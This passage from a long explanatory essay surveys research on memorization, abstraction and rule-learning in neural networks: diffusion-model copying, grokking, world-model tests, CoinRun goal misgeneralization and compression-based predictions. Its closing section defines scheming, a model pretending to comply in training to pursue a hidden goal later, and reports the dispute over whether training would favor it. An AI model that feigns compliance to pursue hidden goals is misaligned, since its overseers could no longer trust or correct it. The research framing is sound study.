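Marion and Wu argue that early stopping largely explains why big commercial models seldom copy. If the rule of 300 steps per image held for Stable Diffusion's 160 million images, copying would begin after 48 billion steps, but the first stage of its training took only 237,000. Applying the rule to Stable Diffusion is an enormous extrapolation from small networks, though the margin is large too. However, the rule describes a training set of distinct images as a whole and doesn't predict when a model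 will copy one picture that appears hundreds of times. Stable Diffusion copied at least 109 images after far fewer than 48 billion steps.

In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu varied the number of training images from 2,048 to 16,384 and the number of weights from 3 million to 201 million. Adding images delayed copying and adding weights made it start earlier, but both improved the pictures, so a lower ratio of data to weights did not simply make a model worse. They conclude that no ratio of capacity to dataset size can explain the results by itself.

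They also found that common measures of picture quality can't detect copying. These measures compare a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A model that copies its training images scores well even against held-out images, because the training and held-out images look alike as groups. Detecting copying requires comparing individual generated pictures with the training set.

### Mosaics of training patches

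Kamb and Ganguli give an unusually exact account of what small convolutional networks have learned when they produce neither copies nor noise. Such a network estimates the noise at each pixel from a patch of surrounding pixels, and applies nearly the same calculation everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It resembles the perfect denoiser above, except that each pixel has its own weighted average, taken over patches from anywhere in any training image. It can therefore copy different parts of a picture from different training images.

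Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. In a finished picture, every pixel must match the majority color of the patch centered on it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch, including the center, have the center pixel's color. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and its edges wrap around, it has room for 16 such stripes, each of which can be black or white. That gives 65,536 different pictures from two training images, and the rule allows other kinds of pictures too.

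This theory involves no trained network, but it predicts what trained networks produce from a given starting noise. On four standard sets of small images, the typical r² between the predicted and actual pictures was at least 0.9 for the best-matching network, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. (The abstract gives 0.94 to 0.96, while the results section has somewhat lower figures for two of the datasets.)

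The theory also predicts the networks' mistakes. Some networks trained on pictures of clothing generated trousers with three legs, and the theory gave the same result from the same starting noise. Late in the process, each pixel depends only on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so the number of legs isn't kept consistent across distant parts of the picture.

Whether a mosaic counts as abstraction depends on which part of the process one looks at. The rule that neighboring patches must fit together is compact and produces pictures unlike anything in the training set. But the theoretical denoiser uses a table of every training patch. Unlike whole images, small patches can be reused in almost any new picture, so good results on held-out images are compatible with looking up stored pieces. The three-legged trousers also suggest that these networks had no variable for the number of legs,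 which is the kind of concept people usually mean when they say a model has learned an abstraction.

Even agreement between networks trained on separate images doesn't settle whether they store training images. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) built patch-based denoisers from two sets of images with no overlap. The two denoisers produced nearly the same pictures as each other and as networks trained on either set. With enough images, the patches from one set become practically interchangeable with those from the other.

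The same paper uses bits to explain when a patch-based denoiser copies. Picking out one of 50,000 training images takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If the noisy patch used to estimate a pixel contains more information than that about which image it came from, the denoiser can identify a single training image and copy the pixel from it. If the patch contains less, many training images remain plausible and the denoiser averages over them. A larger patch or a lower noise level provides more information, while a larger training set raises the number of bits needed. Hunt and colleagues found that trained networks rely on smaller patches as the noise level falls, which keeps them close to the boundary between copying and generalizing.

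Larger image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, Kamb and Ganguli report a typical r² of 0.77 with their patch theory, compared with 0.48 for a denoiser that copies whole images. In many cases the network produced a recognizable object where the theory predicted a patchwork. Hunt and colleagues found a closer match early in training, with r² around 0.9 for networks with attention, but the match weakened as training continued. These networks seem to begin with something like a mosaic and then learn more about how whole objects fit together. The patch theory doesn't explain that later learning, which is a better candidate for abstraction.

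### Typical images come first

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* that diffusion models memorize typical examples first. One might expect them to start with the strangest examples, since their general knowledge helps least with those. The researchers trained the models on 20,000 distinct strings of 16 symbols, generated by an artificial grammar in which some rules were more common than others. The models first learned to produce new strings that followed the grammar. As training continued, they began to reproduce training strings, starting with those made of common parts.

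Chance matches can't explain much of this copying. The grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings, so a model that chose evenly among them would produce one of the 20,000 training strings only about once in 320,000 attempts. Favoring common rules makes matches with typical strings more likely, but copying later became far more frequent than this would explain.

The models also copied pieces of strings before they copied whole ones. Around the time copying began, they produced the most common pieces too often and rare ones not often enough. The researchers call this output "slop", and they saw a similar pattern in models trained on 10,000 photographs of faces. Those models reproduced faces with common combinations of features earlier than faces with unusual combinations.

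This seems to conflict with evidence that unusual examples are more exposed. Nasr and colleagues extracted three one-of-a-kind images from Imagen by targeting unusual ones, and the images whose presence in the training set was easiest to detect were also very unusual. The tests probably measure different things. A model that has learned the general features of faces needs to store only a few more bits to reproduce a typical face exactly, while an unusual image takes many more. A model might therefore store more information about the unusual image than about the typical one, yet reproduce only the typical one.

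This makes extraction harder to interpret, because the copies a model produces most readily may be the ones that required the least memorization.

### Court rulings on copies in model weights

In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about stored copies within a week of each other. The High Court ruled in the Getty case that Stable Diffusion's weights store no copies, and gave Getty permission to appeal the following month. The Munich Regional Court ruled in a case that GEMA, a German music-rights society, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that OpenAI's language models contained the lyrics, and that storing them as numerical weights still counted as copying under German law. That judgment was also open to appeal. The courts applied different laws and had different evidence before them. In Munich, simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce large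 parts of the lyrics, whereas Getty had not asserted that the weights contained any particular photograph.

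## Testing whether the model has learned the underlying rule

A search for stored copies can show that a model has memorized something, but a model without stored copies may still not have learned the rule behind its data. A compression ratio doesn't show whether a model has learned the rule either. Some networks compute an exact rule but take up far more space than a table of the answers, and others predict their data almost perfectly without having learned the rule that generated it.

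### A rule that takes more space than its answers

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 such sums, and each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, to store, so a complete table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule can be written in 13 characters of code, (a + b) % 113, which take about 100 bits.

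Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 weights, or 7.3 million bits at 32 bits each. As a compressed version of the answer table, the network has a compression ratio of about 0.012. Yet it eventually got nearly all of the other 70% right. It fitted its training sums early, but its accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), a pattern called grokking.

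Because the network is so small, Nanda and colleagues could work out how it adds. In the steps below, w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
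3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)). This score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.
4. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The circle accounts for the remainder because a full turn leads back to the starting point. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn, so 100 lands 44/113 of the way around and 50 lands 22/113 of the way around. These add up to 66/113, which is where 37 lands. But 45 lands at 65/113, so close that its score is 0.998. The other frequencies (35, 41, 42 and 52) separate the two. If all five frequencies count equally, the total score is 5 for 37 and 1.4 for 45.

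Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output clearly harmed its performance, while removing everything else cut its already tiny loss by 70%. This is much better evidence than finding wave patterns in the weights, because the network might not have used those patterns.

The network began learning the rule long before its accuracy on new sums improved. For the first 1,400 epochs, it memorized its training sums. Over the next 8,000, it relied increasingly on the trigonometric method for those same sums, but its loss on new ones hardly changed. Accuracy on new sums jumped only after weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, had begun to remove the memorized answers. For thousands of epochs, the network therefore contained both memorized answers and a developing rule, but a held-out test would have shown only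 that it failed to generalize.

Even at the fairly low 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, the network could store about 178,000 bits. That is twice the size of the complete answer table, so lack of space did not force the network to find the rule.

Researchers can also look inside a network and miss the rule. Transformers learn multiplication modulo a prime too, but the analysis that works for addition showed a confusing mixture of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyzed the network differently and found that it uses a simple method. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying two numbers therefore means adding their exponents, and the network does this addition on a circle.

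*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a diffusion model that adds numbers represented by images, so the method isn't limited to transformers that process symbols. But a model that answers correctly may not be using this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums.

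### Complexity during grokking

Much of the 7.3 million bits is probably left over from the random starting weights and the accidents of training. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimated the size of the rest in similar networks, using lossy compression:

1. They replaced each large grid of weights with a low-rank approximation, which rebuilds the grid from a few columns and rows where this saves space.
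2. They rounded the remaining numbers.
3. They checked that the network's loss had changed by less than a fixed tolerance.
4. They compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and searched for the settings that gave the smallest file.

On modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, this estimate rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty stayed complex and never generalized. Epiplexity fell similarly when a model probably found the simple rule behind a cellular automaton. The bzip2-compressed size of the unmodified weights was 30 to 40 times larger than the estimate and stayed almost flat, so it did not reveal the estimate's rise and fall.

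The estimate depends on the compression method. Rounding without the low-rank step did not show the rise and fall in some of the addition and subtraction networks. The tolerance is also large. In the main results, the loss could change by up to 1, which is 1.4 bits per answer if the loss is in nats, the usual units. A random guess has a loss of 6.8 bits. The compressed network may therefore predict noticeably worse than the original.

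Even the networks that generalized were too complex for a useful error bound. The addition networks trained on about 2,550 sums, 20% of the total, and with that many examples the Occam bound guarantees nothing once a network's description exceeds about 7,400 bits. The networks still reached perfect accuracy on new sums. A falling complexity estimate is a useful sign that a network is replacing stored answers with a rule, but the estimate's absolute value is weak evidence of whether the network has found one.

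Song and Ye's study of how large a model must be to grok suggests that learning speed matters as well as capacity. They trained small transformers on half of all the problems in modular division and recorded how many epochs each size took to generalize. They also measured how long the same networks took to memorize random labels containing the same number of bits. The small networks that generalized at once, despite having enough capacity to memorize, learned the task faster than they could have memorized its answers. Larger networks memorized faster, and grokking began near the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing.

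Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the prediction. Song and Ye also predicted that no size would produce consistent grokking for primes above about 168. They found some consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199, so the prediction was right about the trend but not the exact threshold. These results come from tiny networks on one kind of task.

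### Routes without a coherent map

For most models, nobody can read the learned rule from the weights, so researchers test the models' behavior. Accurate predictions can mislead them about whether a model has learned the rule. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Connect Four played on a grid with 1,000 rows and seven columns until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full.

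The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions from one intersection to the next. After training on shortest routes, a transformer found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal numbers, could usually recover the current intersection.

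Vafa and colleagues then ran two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If the intersections or destinations differ, it should allow some continuations after one route but not the other. They also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour, and checked whether the model still reached the destination.

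| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location found by probe | Same-position score | Different-position score | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The detours show that two of the three models can't use a map of Manhattan, even though all three appear to contain one in the first two columns of results. Replacing just 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's success rate from 99% to 69%.

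The random-walk model is a harder case. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its routes, the map included streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional errors don't explain the result. But the model produced valid routes 97% of the time even when the researchers replaced half its turns. It seems to have learned enough about the streets to navigate without fitting them into one consistent map.

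Some of the low scores are also unsurprising, because training only on shortest routes does little to make a model give a legal but roundabout turn the 1% probability that the tests require. The model trained on random walks had more varied routes to learn from, which probably helped, but it also had more training data than the others. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on artificial games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

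Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. (According to the paper's text, every model scored below 40% on this test, but the table gives 53% for one version of Qwen 1.5.) The result shows that a model can solve complete puzzles accurately and still treat incomplete ones inconsistently. These models are now old, so the result is better evidence about the test than about current systems.

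### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well on one task and fail on another that depends on the same rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. The simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

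The researchers then trained the model further to predict this force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. As a control, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

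The experiment shows that predicting orbits very well did not give the model a good starting point for learning about force. The five formulas don't mean that the network contains five laws of gravity, because a formula search will fit some formula to any set of predictions, however poor.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the test to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, but wasn't told that the numbers were forces. Anyone who recognized the inverse-square law could have calculated the other forces from a single value, but most of these models' predictions were also poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so a model can be able to state a rule and still fail to apply it to unlabeled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, and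 these models are more than a year old.

The paper's results for Othello are more favorable to the models than its conclusion suggests. Training a transformer on game records did not make it more likely to treat two sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. But the transformer had evidently learned something reusable, because it reached 95.6% accuracy at saying which color had more pieces on the board, compared with 75.4% for one without the earlier training.

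A model trained to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. This suggests that the model had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves and lost some other information about the board.

### When an approximation counts as an abstraction

Arguably, these models did learn abstractions, but not the ones the researchers were looking for. A summary of the board that gives the right legal moves is useful in a huge number of games. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and we wouldn't call that memorizing the positions of the planets.

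Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) support this reply in *From Kepler to Newton*, using simpler simulated orbits. They traced part of the earlier failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

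Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training. A model that could use the previous 100 positions learned to represent ellipses. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. For a model that could use only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

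The model with ellipses made better predictions because a curve fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Since better prediction means better compression, the model with Kepler's description also compressed the data better than the one with Newton's. The probes show that each model contained the information, but not that the model used it.

Liu and colleagues describe fitting ellipses as effectively memorizing the training distribution. That seems too harsh, because a few numbers define an ellipse and the same method works for orbits outside the training data. But ellipses apply to fewer cases than Newton's law. If a second star passes close to the planet, the planet's orbit is no longer an ellipse, while the law of gravity still holds. An approximation can be a real abstraction and still fail in some situations, so a test has to include the situation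 one cares about.

### Arithmetic with many small rules

General-purpose language models also use methods that fall between a lookup table and a single rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama 3 and two older models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. It found that individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. If a second neuron favored results between 130 and 160, and a third favored results that end in 8, only 158 would get support from all three.

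In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer were enough to account for most of its performance. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a type of heuristic. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. In Pythia, disabling just 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

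The model had enough space to store every answer instead of using heuristics. There are about 500,000 additions of two whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000. A table of the answers would take about 5 million bits, a tiny fraction of what 8 billion weights can store.

The line between heuristics and an algorithm is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The modular addition network also combines partial clues, since each of its five frequencies favors many answers and only their total singles out one. But those clues all follow from one formula that covers every sum, while Llama 3's heuristics have gaps. A neuron that should respond whenever the first number is even may miss some even numbers. Llama 3's wrong answers came mostly from heuristics that gave the correct answer too little support.

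Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of heuristics themselves, as they acknowledge, so they could have missed a less obvious rule. The models they studied also had to answer in a single step and represented a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. A model that writes out its working can carry digits from column to column. These results are therefore weak evidence about how current models do long calculations.

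### A procedure for testing abstraction

Together, these experiments suggest four kinds of test that can help establish whether a model has learned a rule. One example is a language model that answers questions such as "It is 9:00 now. What time will it be in 50 hours?" The rule is addition modulo 24, so the answer is 11:00.

One test is to remove a whole block of combinations from the training data, such as every question that combines a starting time between 6:00 and 11:00 with a wait of 48 to 59 hours, while keeping those times and waits in other questions. Removing questions at random is a weaker test, because most of them still have close neighbors in the training data. Reversed versions of the removed questions, with the two numbers swapped, also need to be removed. In the random split that Nanda and colleagues used, about 30% of the new sums had a reversed version among the training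 sums, so a network that had memorized the training sums could have got those right by learning only that order doesn't matter. Correct answers throughout the missing block rule out a plain lookup table, but not a good set of heuristics. Wrong answers show that the model's method doesn't extend to that block, although it may apply a rule correctly within a smaller range.

One test is to change irrelevant features of the question. The answer should stay the same if the question mentions a different city, or says "two days and two hours" instead of "50 hours". It should change if the wait becomes 51 hours. Both checks are necessary, because a model that always answered 11:00 would pass the first. Passing both is evidence that the answer depends on the right quantities, though a large enough lookup table could also pass. A failure may come from the input's format rather than the lack of a rule,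 as probably happened when Llama 2 had to compress images presented as rarely used tokens.

Researchers can test whether learning transfers to a second task that needs the same rule, such as working out the starting time from the finishing time. They can give a few examples of this task to the model and to an otherwise identical model that never trained on the original questions. If the first model learns faster, something has carried over, but that could be familiarity with the wording. A third task with similar wording and a different rule would help distinguish this from knowledge of the rule. If nothing carries over, the model may still have an abstraction that suits only the first task, as an ellipse suits the prediction of orbits.

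Researchers with access to the weights can look for the variable that represents the answer, change it, and see whether the output changes as the rule predicts. In the modular addition network, rotating each of the five angles by the amount that corresponds to adding 1 should raise the answer by exactly 1. Random changes of the same size serve as a control. Finding the variable with a probe isn't enough, since probes could locate the taxi even in models that failed after a few detours. If the output changes as predicted, that is the best available evidence that the model uses the variable, at least for the inputs tested. If it doesn't, the model may not have learned the rule, or the researchers may have analyzed the wrong variable, as happened with modular multiplication. The model may also have other ways to reach the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled one type of heuristic in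 Llama 3, the others often still produced the right answer.

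## Predicting how learned concepts and goals carry over

A model can learn an abstraction other than the one its developers wanted, because several rules often fit the same training data equally well and differ only on cases the data don't include. This weakens the last step of the four-step inference, that a model's concepts and goals will carry over to new situations because they are abstractions.

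If two rules give every training example the same probability, the data take the same number of bits to encode under both, so the total description lengths differ only by the lengths of the rules. The minimum description length principle then selects the shorter rule, whether or not it is the intended one.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents always started at the left, the coin was always at the far right, and only reaching the coin earned a reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the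 level.

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of this kind, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for. If "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level, the agent cannot learn from any number of such levels which goal the developers intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training in an ambiguous environment can lead to goal misgeneralization. The paper also discusses Richens and Everitt's theorem that a robustly capable agent must have learned how its environment works. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so an agent can understand its environment accurately and still pursue the wrong goal.

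An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects is hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved right and jumped at random. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

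"Go right" is only one description of what the agent learned. It might have been running to the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, which matches the reward estimates better than it matches what the agent did.

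One bit of the right information can settle a choice between goals that 100,000 levels left open. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method that compared images from the new levels with images from the old ones and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A person could then choose a goal by picking one of two pictures. An agent trained toward the chosen goal got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained toward the average of both goals. According to the abstract, the method needs no new reward information, but the better result depended on that choice.

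### When a shortcut has the shorter description

Going right was a perfect substitute for reaching the coin during training. Many shortcuts are imperfect, and then the amount of data matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. If a rule takes L bits to describe and leaves ℓ bits to send for each example, the total for N examples is L + Nℓ. A longer but more accurate rule gives the shorter total once N exceeds

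(L_full − L_short) / (ℓ_short − ℓ_full)

Suppose each label is yes or no and takes one bit to encode without a rule. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and reduces the labels to 0.05 bits per example, while a fuller rule takes 1,000 bits and reduces them to 0.01. The fuller rule gives a shorter total description after 900 / 0.04 = 22,500 examples. The compression ratios in the table include the bits for the rule as well as the data.

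| Examples | Shortcut: total bits | Ratio | Fuller rule: total bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 6.7 | 1,010 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 16.7 | 1,100 | 9.1 |
| 22,500 | 1,225 | 18.4 | 1,225 | 18.4 |
| 100,000 | 5,100 | 19.6 | 2,000 | 50 |

With 10,000 examples, a developer who chose the model with the higher compression ratio would choose the shortcut. If the shortcut is perfect in training, more data of the same kind never changes that choice. After a million examples, the shortcut has a ratio of 10,000, while a fuller rule that is equally accurate has a ratio of 1,000. CoinRun resembles this case, although its agents were maximizing reward rather than minimizing code length.

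Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each image also contained clues besides the digit's shape. In one experiment, shape always gave the right answer, and the digit's color gave it 75% of the time. Color is easier to learn but leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Networks trained on few images relied on color, and networks trained on more images relied on shape, as the theory predicts.

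In another experiment, the intended rule, based on shape, was less accurate than one that required memorization. The researchers changed 15% of the labels at random, so shape could predict only 85% of them. A column of pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 100 random patterns. Red meant "at least 5" for half of the patterns, and green did for the other half. A network that had memorized the patterns could combine them with the color to predict every label. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied mainly on shape. With more data, they switched to the memorized patterns, which would not help with images containing new patterns.

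This is a counterexample to the idea that better compression makes a rule more likely to carry over. Switching to memorized patterns shortened the total description because each pattern appeared in enough images to be worth storing. But the switch also replaced a rule about digits with something close to a lookup table. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes make a network more robust.

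The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many versions of the two experiments. Networks stopped using color sooner when it was made less reliable. According to the theory and the paper's text, adding more patterns should delay the switch to memorizing them, but one caption describes the opposite effect.

The correlation is impressive, but it is only limited evidence about short programs. To estimate a rule's length, Marty and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data in which only one clue was informative, and added up its excess loss while it learned. A "short" rule is therefore one that this network learns quickly. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each clue separately predicts which one it will use when several are available. The experiment used small networks and clues that were easy to separate, and the trained networks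 switched rules more gradually than the theory's ideal learner.

This measure of length also suggests how pretraining could help. A model that already has most of the concepts in the fuller rule may need far fewer bits to learn it. If pretraining cuts the fuller rule's length from 1,000 bits to 200 and leaves the shortcut's at 100, the fuller rule gives the shorter total description after 2,500 examples instead of 22,500.

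### Rare situations

Training data may include examples that distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, but too few to matter. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on each of a fraction π of examples saves only πΔ bits per example on average. When π is small, the rule therefore contributes little to the excess description length, which measures what a network has learned that helps on new data.

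A rule that saves 1 bit on one example in a million saves 10 bits over ten million examples. If the rule takes 50 bits to describe, the shortest total description leaves it out. The saving would hardly change the compression ratio anyway. If each example takes 1,000 bits before compression and 100 bits after, saving 10 bits raises the ratio from 10 to 10.0000001.

A confident mistake takes more bits to encode. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, encoding that answer takes about 20 bits. A rule that fixes the mistake would then remove about 200 bits over the ten cases, which is more than the 50 bits needed to encode the rule. But the reduction depends on how often the situation occurs and how low a probability the model gives the right answer, not on how much harm a mistake would do. A rule for a situation that never occurs in training removes no bits.

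Average reward has the same weakness. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider an agent that can earn between 0 and 1 in each level. If only 1% of levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, pursuing the substitute lowers average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

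The share of training levels that must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one varies by game. Randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results for Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents. In two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three maze games, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one, while 1% was enough in the third.

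The kind of variety in training also matters, so a developer can't safely apply a threshold from one task to another. Rohin Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that CoinRun agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within one corner of a maze, agents kept using location as a guide until the area where it could appear was quite large.

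A training program can look for levels where the agent earns much less reward than it could, instead of waiting for rare levels to come up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this shortfall regret, which is different from the prequential regret of a code. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is small can't have misgeneralized badly within the set of levels available to the program. Their methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training, but didn't always work, especially in a game with keys and chests, where the program had trouble estimating how much an agent could have earned. The methods also depend on the developer being able to reward the right behavior in a distinguishing level once the program finds one.

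### The description language

The shorter of two rules is not always the same rule in every language. Let K_A(x) and K_B(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs for x in two general-purpose programming languages. Then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of an interpreter for language B written in language A. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, so it hardly matters when x is a gigabyte of text. It can matter a great deal when comparing two goals. Suppose "reach the coin" takes 60 bits in language A and 90 in language B, while "go right" takes 90 bits in A and 60 in B. An interpreter of 10,000 bits would easily allow for both results, so the mathematics doesn't determine which goal is simpler.

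For a neural network, the language that matters is whatever its architecture, starting weights and training make easy to learn. People's intuitions are a poor guide to it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained similar networks to find colored shapes in mazes, but their agents generally relied more on shape than on color.

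Brown and Young also found that goals carry over in a fairly orderly way. They trained 108 agents, most of them on one goal and then another, and had them choose between pairs of objects that included unfamiliar shapes and colors. They used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences among these objects.

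The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's other features. Reversing the order of the goals could significantly change the final preferences. A compression ratio for the last stage's data would not capture these effects, and neither would a perfect measure of each goal's simplicity.

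What a model already tends to do can also break a tie between rules. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a model that chooses among several fixed ways of behaving, called policies. If policy i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and the model's overall average reward is R, training changes the policy's score at a rate of

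wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

and policies with higher scores become more likely. Suppose three policies have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first two always earn 1 while the third earns nothing. The average reward is 0.8, so the scores change at rates of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The first policy gains on the second although both earn the same reward, because the model uses it more often.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model to demonstrate how training selects policies. They first taught it to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. Rewarding correct answers to questions labeled A made the model almost always answer as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The experiment proves that such a failure is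 possible, but because the researchers deliberately trained both policies into the model, it doesn't measure how often the failure arises by itself.

### The dispute over scheming

Some researchers use simplicity to predict whether advanced models will scheme, that is, pretend to comply during training so they can pursue a hidden goal later. A perfect schemer gives the same outputs in training as an honest model, so the training data have the same code length under both. Researchers disagree about which of the two models has the shorter description, and whether training would favor it for that reason.

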